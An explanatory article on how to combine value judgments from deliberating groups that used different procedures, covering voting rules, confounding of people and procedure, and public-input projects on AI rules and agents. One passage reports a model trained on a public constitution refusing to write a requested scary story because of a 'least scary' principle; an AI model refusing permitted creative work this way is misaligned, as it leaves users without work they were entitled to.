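# Combining value judgments from groups that deliberated under different procedures

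## Why results from different groups do not simply add up

Governments, researchers and some AI developers ask groups of ordinary people questions of value, such as whether a city should build a cable car, how the law should treat drug possession, or when a chatbot should refuse a request. In October 2025, for instance, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on AI regulation in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. A *deliberating group* is a set of people who receive information, discuss a question and then give a judgment, individually or together. Political scientists more often write about "mini-publics", a narrower class. Farrell, Curato and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberative Mini-Publics*, reserve that name for groups whose members the organiser picked at random to form, as far as possible, a representative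 subset of the population. Many community groups that discuss AI would not meet that standard.

Adding up votes or averaging percentages is a safe way to get one answer from several groups that considered the same question if they all worked in the same way, but they rarely do. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a 2020 study for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries), Česnulaitytė sorted 289 cases into twelve models. The average citizens' assembly had 90 members, who met for almost 19 days over about eleven months. The average deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they discuss an issue, had 226 participants and lasted 1.6 days. Consensus conferences averaged 16 people and four days.

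### What the organiser fixes

The *procedure* is everything the organiser fixes: recruitment, size, length, mode (in person or online, speech or text), briefing, prompt, facilitation, response form and closing rule. Harris (2019), in *Deliberative mini-publics*, gives a similar list of design choices, and several of them matter more than they appear to. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė note in a companion chapter of the OECD study that an open invitation tends to bring in people who are older, male, well educated and affluent, which is why the cases they studied all recruited by some form of lottery. Briefings also differ. Experts came to the meetings in 79% of the processes for which the two had data, but participants could request information and invite their own speakers in only 35%. Planning Cells, a German model, leave small groups to talk without a facilitator, which saves money but risks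 letting confident members dominate.

The prompt includes the wording of each *item*, meaning one proposed norm or question that a group judges. "An AI system should decline to give medical advice" and "An AI system should decline to give medical advice even to people who cannot reach a doctor" are different items, and a group that accepts one may well reject the other. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė relay advice to build the trade-off into the question, but two organisers who follow it can still build in different trade-offs.

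The *closing rule* turns a group's discussion into a result. Farrell and colleagues mention a show of hands, a secret ballot, and a common statement that records both shared views and disagreements; some groups combine these. A group's procedure cannot be inferred from its name. Česnulaitytė reclassified five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as citizens' juries because they followed the jury model, which is smaller and shorter.

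### Four kinds of output

What a group hands over at the end is its *output*, and outputs come in four main kinds.

Some groups produce a set of individual answers. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* describes a weekend in Philadelphia at which 175 registered voters gave their views on 65 policy proposals before and after discussing them. Fewer than half of the Democrats at first supported requiring voters to show a government photo ID obtained with proof of citizenship; afterwards 57% did, according to the election news site Votebeat (2025). Participants did not have to agree with each other. Individual answers are the easiest output to reuse, since an analyst can recount them in whatever way seems fit.

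Rankings record more information about each person's view, and the result depends more on the rule used to count them. At a meeting on 21–22 October 2023, members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use ranked five ways of treating possession of cannabis for personal use. The organisers repeatedly eliminated the option with the fewest votes and passed each of its ballots to the next choice marked on it.

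| Option | First preferences | Health diversion out | Tolerance out | Status quo out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legalisation and regulation | 36 | 36 | 38 | 38 |
| Comprehensive health-led approach | 23 | 25 | 32 | 39 |
| Status quo | 10 | 13 | 13 | – |
| Tolerance | 9 | 9 | – | – |
| Health diversion | 8 | – | – | – |
| Ballots with no further choice marked | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Legalisation led by 13 votes on first preferences but lost by one in the end. If the organisers had declared the most popular first choice the winner, the same 86 ballots would have produced the opposite recommendation, though members might have voted differently under that rule. Nine ballots, nine times the winning margin, ran out of choices before the end. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported one member's complaint that the organisers had not explained the vote properly and that a number of people had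 marked only one option, but the chair was not persuaded.

A third kind of output is a verdict on whether a proposal passed. newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, a guide from an Australian foundation that runs such juries, recommends an 80% supermajority for a final decision, though it adds that juries rarely need to vote. The Dutch G1000 model requires only a majority. In Steenwijkerland in 2017, about 250 residents, together with civil servants, employers and experts, used that model to discuss how their municipality could become energy neutral. A proposal with 70% support would have passed there but failed under newDemocracy's recommended threshold. Groups may also ask their participants different questions. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė describe a rule of thumb that about 80% of participants must say they "would be fine with" a recommendation, which people can say about a recommendation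 they would not choose.

Finally, a group may produce an agreed text. In 1999, fourteen Australians at a consensus conference on gene technology in food recommended a Gene Technology Office to ensure the labelling of genetically modified foods, and a licence fee for the companies that sell them. Such texts come without percentages, so a reader cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether all fourteen wanted the fee or a few gave way on it to get the labels.

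### People, procedure and chance

Even when two groups produce the same kind of output on the same item, their results can differ because of the people consulted, the procedures used, or chance. The *community effect* is the part of the difference that comes from the people, and the *procedure effect* is the part that comes from the procedures.

In a hypothetical case, people in community A read about a proposed norm for an hour and then answer a poll, and 70% accept it. In community B, another organiser holds a two-day panel, and 40% of its members accept the same norm in the same words. (A's respondents discussed nothing, so strictly speaking they were not a deliberating group, but someone who collects public input will probably end up with both kinds of result.) The difference could mean that community B is less friendly to the norm, or that two days of discussion turned people against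 it.

To divide up the 30 points one needs a number that nobody collected, namely the percentage of B that would have accepted the norm after an hour's reading and a poll. Call it *x*. Then

30 = (70 − *x*) + (*x* − 40)

The first bracket is the community effect, the difference between the two communities under one procedure. The second is the procedure effect, the difference between the two procedures within one community. The brackets add up to 30 whatever *x* is.

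| If *x* were | Community effect | Procedure effect | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 0 | 30 | The communities agree; the panel lowered support |
| 55 | 15 | 15 | Half and half |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | The communities disagree; the panel changed nothing |
| 90 | −20 | 50 | B is friendlier to the norm than A; the panel more than halved its support |
| 20 | 50 | −20 | B is much less friendly than A; the panel raised its support |

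All five stories fit the data perfectly. In the fourth, a developer who concluded that B dislikes the norm would have reversed the two communities' views.

The percentage of A that would have accepted the norm after a two-day panel is also unknown, and it need not lead to the same split. Discussion might move A by five points and B by 25, in which case there is no single procedure effect. Running both procedures in both communities would supply both missing numbers.

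More participants would make the estimates of the 70 and the 40 more precise but would add no information about *x*. With 100 independent answers on each side, the usual 95% margin puts the gap between about 17 and 43 points. With 10,000 on each side, it narrows to between 29 and 31.

That calculation also overstates the panel's reliability, because people who have spent two days talking to each other no longer give independent answers. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, separate this problem from that of small samples. The median group in the OECD's database has 40 members, and if 60% of a population favours a policy, random samples of 40 will mostly show support anywhere from 45% to 75% even before discussion. Once discussion begins, one persuasive speaker can change the views of the whole group. Spada and Peixoto therefore treat each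 group as a single cluster in a trial, as a medical researcher might treat a village that received a vaccine together. Averaging out the peculiarities of one conversation requires more groups under the same procedure, not more members in the group. On this view, the panel in B provides little more than one observation, however large it is.

The effects of people and procedure are hard to separate because the procedure influences who takes part. Most people decline invitations to deliberate (the median acceptance rate in the OECD data is 4%), and Spada and Peixoto observe that shorter events often have higher acceptance rates. A two-day panel in B would probably attract people with more free time and more patience for meetings than an hour's poll would. Whether to attribute any resulting difference in judgments to the people or the procedure is a matter of convention.

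Statisticians call two causes *confounded* when they vary together, so that we cannot separate their effects using the data. In real deliberations, procedure is often confounded with country. Česnulaitytė observes that organisers have tended to choose the model they already know, so different models are common in different countries. All 247 Planning Cell panels in the OECD data took place in Germany or Japan, and every citizens' council took place in Austria or Germany. Comparing a German Planning Cell with a Canadian citizens' jury therefore means comparing countries as well as procedures.

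World Wide Views, a method that the Danish Board of Technology developed before the 2009 climate summit, makes results from different groups easier to compare by giving every group the same procedure. In 2015 around 10,000 people in dozens of countries met on the same day, watched the same videos, and voted individually on the same questions. Differences between countries in those votes are much easier to attribute to the people, though recruitment may explain part of them, since some countries included volunteers along with randomly selected citizens. The organisers had to settle everything in advance to make the votes comparable. Česnulaitytė judges the method better suited to a snapshot of opinion on options already under negotiation than to detailed recommendations that reflect local circumstances.

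This is not possible when the groups have already met under different procedures. Suppose that 1,000 people answered the poll in A and 40 sat on the panel in B. Pooling everyone's answers gives 69% acceptance, which is close to A's result. Averaging the two percentages gives 55%, which describes an imaginary public in which half the people have read for an hour and half have deliberated for two days. It is hard to think of a decision for which that is the right public to consult.

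### Two borrowed bodies of method

Voting theory, which goes back to the eighteenth century, studies fair rules for combining judgments. Theorists set conditions that a fair rule must meet, such as treating all voters alike or ranking one option above another when everyone prefers it, and work out which rules meet them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets even a short list of mild-looking conditions. In a case like the Irish cannabis ballot, theorists can establish exactly which rules favour which option and which conditions each rule fails to meet. But they mostly assume that all voters share the same list of options and take their preferences as given, so a ballot marked after an hour's reading counts the same as one marked after two days of argument.

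Researchers in medicine and psychology use meta-analysis to combine many studies of the same question. The analyst takes an estimate and its margin of error from each study, gives more weight to the more precise estimates, and checks whether the results vary more than sampling error would explain. If they do, analysts often assume that each study has its own true value, and estimate the average and spread of those values. This fits the problem better, because it allows 70% and 40% both to be correct. But it can't explain the spread unless there are enough studies in which the suspected cause varies independently of everything else. It also requires a number and a margin of error from every group, and the Australian text on gene technology has neither.

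Neither body of methods was designed to merge the judgments of groups that deliberated under different procedures. Even the easier case of combining results from identical groups is largely untried. Spada and Peixoto suggest recruiting one large representative sample, dividing it at random among many identical groups and averaging their conclusions, but they know of nobody who has done this. They expect the averaging to be fairly simple when every group ranks the same predetermined options. When groups write their own options, each group ranks a different list, and Spada and Peixoto doubt that a legitimate way to combine the lists will be easy to find.

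## Public-input projects that an AI developer might want to merge

Spada and Peixoto's worry about groups that judge different lists of options already applies to public input on AI. Since 2023, AI developers and their partners have asked people to vote on rules for a chatbot, rank a chatbot's responses, and discuss what AI agents should be allowed to do. The participants in several of these projects never talked to each other.

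### Voting on rules

Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023, is the earliest of the projects described here. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic already trained Claude on a "constitution", a list of principles. A model chooses which of two responses better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", and the chatbot is trained to give responses like the chosen ones. For this project, the two organisations drew up a second constitution from public votes.

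For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that was representative by age, gender, income and geography. The survey company's tools did not cover race. They excluded anyone who had not recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They received a page of instructions and answers to some common questions, but no balanced briefing and no chance to discuss anything. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven on Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants could add their own after voting 30 times. This produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person,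 but the average for 1,002 people would be 38. It would be about 35 for 1,094 people, the combined size of the two opinion groups they report. Anyone who reuses the data should recount the voters.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model could not report anything. Some AI agents now can, so a developer might well want to know what people think of that statement.

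To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues used *group-aware consensus*, a score that rewards agreement across groups of people who otherwise vote differently. Polis finds these groups by placing participants on a two-dimensional map, according to how they voted, and looking for clusters. In this case it found two. The score of a statement *s* is the product of the agreement rates in all *n* groups:

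GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | group 1, *s*) × *P*(agree | group 2, *s*) × … × *P*(agree | group *n*, *s*)

Each *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. The score is 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees and 1 if everyone in every group does.

This can reverse an ordinary majority count, as two statements from RadicalxChange's *Geneva Reflections* show. *Geneva Reflections* lists votes on AI both in total and for two groups of participants. The last column multiplies the raw shares.

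| Statement (shortened) | All voters | Group 1 | Group 2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must report how systems respond when users try to disengage | 28 of 36 (78%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 0.40 |
| AI as it exists erodes autonomy and consent | 23 of 31 (74%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 15 of 19 (79%) | 0.55 |

The first statement is slightly more popular overall, but most of the smaller group did not agree with it, so it scores much lower. That group has only 12 voters, so one changed vote would move the score by 0.08.

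Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's constitution contained 95 and they wanted the two constitutions to be comparable in training. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% agreement in each of the two groups, so a statement with 84% in each would have missed it. A norm's absence from the public constitution is therefore poor evidence that Americans rejected it, and someone merging constitutions should check the original votes.

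The scores also aren't comparable between projects. If 85% of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.72 with two groups but 0.61 with three. The groups themselves depend on who voted. If an analyst adds a second community's votes and reruns the clustering, the groups may change, which may change a statement's score even if nobody has changed their mind about it.

Three researchers then combined similar statements by hand, and the team reworded the results as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be easily understandable" and a statement that answers should be clear and concise became one principle. This kept an idea from getting extra weight just because several people had thought of it, but participants never voted on some of the final wording. The finished constitution has 75 principles. Huang and colleagues did not weight them by importance or ask participants what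 should happen when two conflict.

Anthropic trained one model on this constitution and another on the company's own constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. These results show that a developer can train on public principles without making the model less capable. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model follows the principles.

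The Collective Intelligence Project later took the same approach to smaller communities. Its *Community Models* describes three: Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy, Nigerian digital influencers, and the Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison terms. Each community wrote and voted on principles in Polis, and group-aware consensus again determined which to keep. This time, the system applies the principles without retraining a model. It checks each user's question against the community's constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft against the principles and revises it.

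The shared method makes these results the easiest to compare with the American constitution, but the communities had very different needs. The Second Life Project wanted a chatbot that would always send people to a lawyer before a parole officer, because what they told a therapist employed by the parole department could get back to their parole agent. Averaging this with the views of Nigerian influencers would be silly, but a developer could reasonably keep it as a rule for one group of users. All three communities finished their constitutions, but the Collective Intelligence Project found that members made little use of the resulting chatbots, partly because individuals can tell an ordinary chatbot what they want.

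### Judging responses

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about specific responses instead of general rules. It recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and ranked four possible responses to each. Three reflected different opinions about how best to answer, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants also explained their rankings, rated criteria for a good response and could add their own.

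OpenAI wanted to compare these preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, but participants did not read the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same four responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

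This 80% measures how often people's rankings matched one model's interpretation of a long document, so it isn't equivalent to 80% support in a poll. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might interpret the document differently. Someone could also agree with most of the rankings and still object to the rule behind them.

OpenAI then had to infer rules from the rankings. In one approach, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they improved the match with the rankings. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the written explanations supported them. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others, taking into account risks that participants had not considered, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants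 whether they agreed with the final proposals, so those proposals partly reflect the company's own judgment.

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released more of what participants in the 2025 study had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of criteria for responses to particular prompts. It comes from the same data collection as the 2025 study, so a developer that merged the two as separate consultations would count the same thousand people twice.

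For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from -10 to 10. A positive rating meant the response should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and a rating further from zero meant the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so the average rating of each one is its author's rating.

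After cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained. The full version of the dataset keeps all the criteria, about 15 per prompt, including those that conflict. The core version has at most four per prompt. To produce it, the researchers used language models, with human review, to rephrase every criterion as a positive goal, merge those that meant the same thing, and select the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other.

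The core version's criteria are more usable, but they hide disagreement. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the full version, the model should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Under another, it should include relevant Islamic context. Both criteria had positive average ratings, but neither is in the core version.

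The core version still predicts people's preferences about as well as the full one. Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. With either version, participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined all the rankings for each prompt into one, the scores ordered about three quarters of the pairs the same way. The core version is therefore a reasonable summary of what the crowd preferred overall, but it is unsuitable for finding out whether two communities disagree.

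An American project on political bias could also be merged with CoVal. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for evaluating models, with over 70% consensus across political groups on what counts as bias. The output is similar in form to CoVal's, but all the participants were American and the subject was much narrower.

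### Discussing AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or paying a bill, so they raise questions that the 2023 project on chatbots did not cover. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes an industry-wide forum on these agents, held in November 2025 with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. It was separate from the lab's deliberation on AI regulation a month earlier. The 503 participants came from nationally representative samples of the United States and India. Outside organisations and academics checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants then discussed the issues in small groups online and questioned experts.

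Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* used Deliberative Polling, so its output is a set of individual survey answers. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of making assumptions, and they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions. The page for its July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists the 2025 forum among earlier polls but doesn't list a 2026 one. For now, a developer should plan on having one round of results.

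Global Dialogues, another programme of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reaches a wider public but takes less of each person's time. By CIP's count, six rounds in 2025 involved over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries. CIP told a reader who asked about its methods that the sixth round, on agents, had 1,000 participants from around 70 countries. Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes, according to CIP's *Global Dialogues*. CIP recruits through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants online. Some questions are repeated in every round, and outside organisations can submit others.

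The sessions take place on Remesh, a platform for what its users call collective dialogues. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains how these work. Participants learn about an issue, answer open questions in writing, evaluate some of each other's answers, and then see a selection of representative views. Since nobody can read a thousand answers, software estimates how much each participant would agree with the answers they haven't seen. A reported percentage may therefore include many estimated votes, and an analyst who treats these as real votes will overstate the precision of the result.

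### The procedures side by side

| Project | Participants | What they saw | How they answered | Time or workload | What a developer can use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | 1,002 US adults who had heard of generative AI | Short instructions and other people's statements | Agree, disagree or pass; could add statements | Could finish after 40 votes | 75 principles; anonymised votes |
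| Community Models | Three communities in different circumstances | Principles from other members | Votes in Polis | Not published | One constitution per community |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Prompts with four responses each | Rankings and written reasons | 5 to 20 prompts | Rankings; proposed changes to the Model Spec |
| CoVal (2026) | The same people | The same prompts, with six criteria each | Ratings from -10 to 10; could add criteria | Part of the same task | About 15,000 criteria, or up to four per prompt |
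| Industry-wide forum (2025) | 503 people in the US and India | Vetted briefing and expert answers | Survey answers, with small-group discussion | Not given in the summaries | Survey results |
| Global Dialogues, sixth round (2025) | 1,000 people in around 70 countries | Questions, and answers from other participants | Survey answers, written answers and evaluations | 15 to 60 minutes | Percentages and written answers |

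Almost everything varies at once, including the subject: participants in the forum considered agents, while those in OpenAI's study considered chatbot responses.

The projects also differ, less obviously, in how general their items are. The public constitution calls for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". CoVal's core criteria call for much the same when a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. But when a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, the core criteria call for the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones and to avoid expressing personal opinions. An analyst could count the second prompt as support for the general principle or as an exception to it.

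General principles can also have effects that voters probably did not intend. One of the 75 principles is "Choose the response that is least scary." When Huang and colleagues asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused, while the one trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story. The Collective Intelligence Project similarly concluded from its work with communities that people easily agree an AI should be fair or respectful, but find it much harder to say what this means in practice.

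The organisers' accounts of these projects describe one consultation informing another, which is much less than pooling their results. For new consultations, a more promising design is to put the same people through several procedures. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, did this at Google DeepMind with 746 people, who helped to divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent speak for them in a discussion, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Their views changed more when they took part in the discussion themselves than when an agent represented them. The study compared procedures, and participants interacted only with AI, so it provides little evidence about discussion between humans. But it kept the population constant, unlike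 the projects in the table.

### Does the public want agents to ask first?

The forum and the sixth round of Global Dialogues are the best candidates for merging, because both covered whether an agent should get its user's approval. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten participants in the dialogue preferred systems that ask permission before acting, even if this makes them slower. The question was about high-stakes situations such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that forum participants became more open to agents in medicine and finance if there were safeguards such as "requiring approval before finalizing an action".

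Global Dialogues asked what kind of agent people prefer, while the forum's finding is about whether people would accept agents for risky tasks, given certain safeguards. The two findings therefore don't amount to two public votes for the norm "An agent should ask before it acts". Someone who prefers an agent that asks may still not want any agent involved in medical decisions. Someone else may accept a medical agent with an approval step but prefer one without it. So the eight-in-ten figure is almost no help in estimating what percentage of the same people would accept the forum's proposal.

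The kind of approval may also differ. An agent that compares flights, chooses one, fills in the passenger's details and stops to ask before paying has sought approval before finalising the purchase. Whether it has asked "before acting" depends on whether choosing the flight counts as an action. Global Dialogues also mentioned slower performance, and people might favour approval more if nobody had reminded them of that drawback.

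Seemingly minor differences in wording may matter a lot. In its summary of the sixth round, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 38% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. In its review of 2025, it reports 58% for a question about *local* elected representatives. The first figure appears in a passage about North America, so a difference in region could explain some of the gap. An analyst who treated both figures as answers to the same question would be off by 20 points on one of them.

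The response forms are hard to compare because the summaries omit important details. The Collective Intelligence Project gives an approximate percentage without the exact question or the possible answers. Stanford and Meta give no approval percentages, so "more open" could mean a rise from 20% to 35% or from 55% to 80%, and a developer might act differently in the two cases.

The briefings differed too. Forum participants had vetted materials, experts and a discussion, whereas the account of the dialogue round mentions no briefing on agents. The closest match to the dialogue round would therefore be the forum's first survey, which participants answered before they deliberated. Pooling the forum's later answers with the dialogue would mix in the effect of deliberation.

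As for population, an analyst could restrict the comparison to Americans and Indians. The dialogue had about 14 participants per country on average. It probably had more in India and the United States, since Prolific says it stratified the Global Dialogues sample by population size as well as region, but the subsamples would still be small. People who sign up for online studies may also be more comfortable with technology than other people in their country.

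The two projects were not independent either. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the dialogue round as "developed in close partnership" with the forum, and its findings fed into the forum's preparation. The organisation also helped vet the forum's briefing materials. This makes it more likely that the questionnaires share some items, which would be very useful. But the same people may have framed the issue for both groups, so agreement between the results is weaker evidence than if two separate teams had produced them.

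The published summaries don't show that any question about approval was the same in both projects. To check, an analyst would need the forum's full results report, which Meta links to, and the questionnaire and data from the sixth dialogue. If the wording of a question matches, the analyst can compare Americans with Americans and Indians with Indians. If not, a developer can still cite both projects as reasons to give users control over risky actions, but has no basis for a combined percentage.

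## How far procedure changes what groups conclude

An experiment can measure the effect of procedure, which nobody could isolate in communities A and B. A researcher randomly assigns people from one pool to different procedures and asks everyone the same questions. Any difference between the groups' answers comes from the procedure or from chance.

Few researchers have done this with deliberating groups, and those who have mostly measured changes in individual attitudes. Those changes don't by themselves show whether the groups' conclusions would change, which is what someone merging results needs to know. An average shift of 0.2 points on a five-point scale might tip a close vote on a norm, or it might make no difference because nearly everyone already accepted the norm.

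### Length, size and experts

Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, compared four deliberation formats in the United States. Between August and November 2012, 961 people in four cities discussed, in 76 groups, whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits. Another 377 people received the same background reading, which took about an hour, but had no discussion.

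| Format | People per group | Discussion | Experts | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief Citizens' Deliberation | 12 | One 2-hour meeting | None | 1 |
| Online Deliberative Polling | 12 | Four weekly teleconferences, 5 hours in total | Three, through recorded answers | 1 |
| Community Deliberation | 12 | Two 2.5-hour meetings and about an hour online | Two, on a discussion board | 2 |
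| Citizens' Panel | 24–30 | 20 hours over three days | Seven, in person | 5 |

Everyone answered a survey before and after taking part. The next table shows how much further each format shifted attitudes than reading alone did, on a scale from 1 to 5. Standard errors are in brackets, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the readers.

| Attitude (shortened) | Brief | Online | Community | Panel |
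| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is important to know the evidence when choosing a treatment | 0.04 (0.06) | 0.14* (0.05) | 0.11* (0.05) | 0.27* (0.07) |
| Medical research matters more than the doctor's knowledge of the patient | 0.19* (0.08) | 0.05 (0.08) | 0.22* (0.07) | 0.17 (0.11) |
| Evidence should come before preferences | 0.00 (0.06) | 0.00 (0.05) | 0.10 (0.06) | 0.23* (0.09) |

The panels had the largest effect on two of the three attitudes. On the third, a two-hour meeting had about the same effect (0.19) as a 20-hour panel (0.17). Only the 0.19 is marked as statistically significant, because fewer people sat on panels, which makes the panel estimate less precise.

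Whether shifts of this size would change a conclusion depends on where people started. In every format the average on the importance of evidence was already 4.4, so a norm that doctors and patients should know the evidence would have passed easily in all of them. Opinion on putting evidence before preferences was much more evenly balanced, with averages after deliberation of 2.9 in the brief and online formats, 3.0 in Community Deliberation and 3.2 on the panels, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. A two-hour meeting and a panel could plausibly have reached opposite results in a majority vote on that norm, but the averages can't confirm this because they don't show how many people were on each side.

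The panels may have moved further towards evidence because they had more time or met more experts, or simply because they saw more examples in which following the evidence was clearly beneficial. They discussed all five cases, while groups in the brief and online formats discussed only one, about whether to use a regional hospital with more experience or a smaller local one. Following the evidence in that case could hurt the town, since its own hospital would lose business. In the other four, according to Carman and colleagues, following the evidence would clearly improve the community's health. Three survey questions concerned the hospital case, which every group discussed, and no format significantly shifted the answers to any of them.

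Comparisons between formats are also limited because the formats drew partly different sorts of people. Carman and colleagues feared that only a small, unusual group would agree in advance to join whichever of the four formats they were assigned, so they asked recruits to accept at least two. They randomly assigned recruits to deliberation or reading, then randomly assigned each deliberator to one of the formats that person was willing and able to attend. The panels therefore included only people willing to spend most of three days deliberating, while the brief meetings also included people who were not.

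For this reason the 2015 paper compares each format only with the readers. Carman and colleagues compared the formats directly in a separate 2014 report, adjusting for people's willingness to take part. About a third of participants were willing to join any of the four formats. These people were assigned among the formats by ordinary randomization, so an analyst with the original data could compare the formats more cleanly by looking only at them.

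Two other features of the trial call for caution. Only 98 people sat on panels, which at 24 to 30 per panel means about four panels. If Spada and Peixoto are right to treat each group as a single cluster, the most striking results in the table come from about four conversations. Attendance also varied: 91% of those assigned to reading took part, but only 68% of those assigned to the online and community formats. (Anyone who reuses the paper should work from the figures for each format, because the published effect for all deliberation is roughly the sum of the four effects and not their average.)

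The trial's sponsor wanted to know what the public thought as well as which format worked. *Understanding an informed public's views on the role of evidence* pools the judgments of all 76 groups across procedures into a single answer, which the summary doesn't divide by format. Participants considered evidence essential to good care but believed that personal choice or a doctor's judgment could override it. The panels moved furthest towards putting evidence before preferences, so they might have allowed fewer exceptions than the two-hour groups.

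### In person or online

The effect of meeting online rather than in person is easier to isolate than the effect of length, since an organiser can run the same agenda both ways. *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes a trial in which Nesta, a British innovation foundation, did this. Between July and November 2025, Nesta ran 36 workshops on AI in public services, half of them online and half in Newcastle, Birmingham or London. It randomly assigned 280 people to the workshops, about eight to each. Every workshop lasted three and a half hours and used the same materials, core team of facilitators and digital platform.

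Participants answered questions about their comfort with AI in the public sector, its benefits to society, their trust in it, their knowledge of it and their ability to influence decisions about it. Across all five topics, answers rose by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between in-person and online workshops. Participants enjoyed the in-person workshops a little more, rating them 9.26 out of 10, compared with 8.75 for the online ones.

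This is decent evidence that moving a workshop online does not drastically change its effect on people, but much weaker evidence that online and in-person groups reach the same conclusions. Suppose in-person participants became more comfortable with AI without trusting it more, while online participants came to trust it more without becoming more comfortable. Both groups could have an average shift of 0.39 and still recommend different rules. The average also includes knowledge, and people can learn the same facts and draw different conclusions from them. Nesta's article does not report the five shifts separately for each mode, or what the workshops recommended.

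The trial may have missed a difference between in-person and online groups that was large relative to the average attitude shift of 0.39 points. If attitudes had risen by 0.49 in person and 0.29 online, the average would have been the same. Nesta argues that any difference the trial missed was probably smaller than half a point, because it detected a difference of that size in enjoyment. But participants rated enjoyment out of ten and attitudes on a five-point scale, where half a point is more than the average shift. The article omits the margin of error for the difference in attitude shifts, which would show how large a difference the trial could have missed. Nesta also has a stake in the answer because it offers to design deliberations for clients, though it does warn that the results may not hold on Zoom or Teams.

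Mock juries gave similar results. In *Virtually the same?* (2026), 317 people watched a video of a trial about a car accident and then deliberated in 54 juries, 24 in person and 30 virtual. Most outcomes did not differ significantly, but in-person jurors interrupted each other far more often and covered more topics, while virtual jurors reported making more mental effort. The virtual jurors were also younger, wealthier and better educated, although the researchers had recruited both sets in the same way. Going online might therefore change a group's conclusions by changing who takes part, even if it has no effect on how people reason. Nesta's random assignment would not reveal such an effect.

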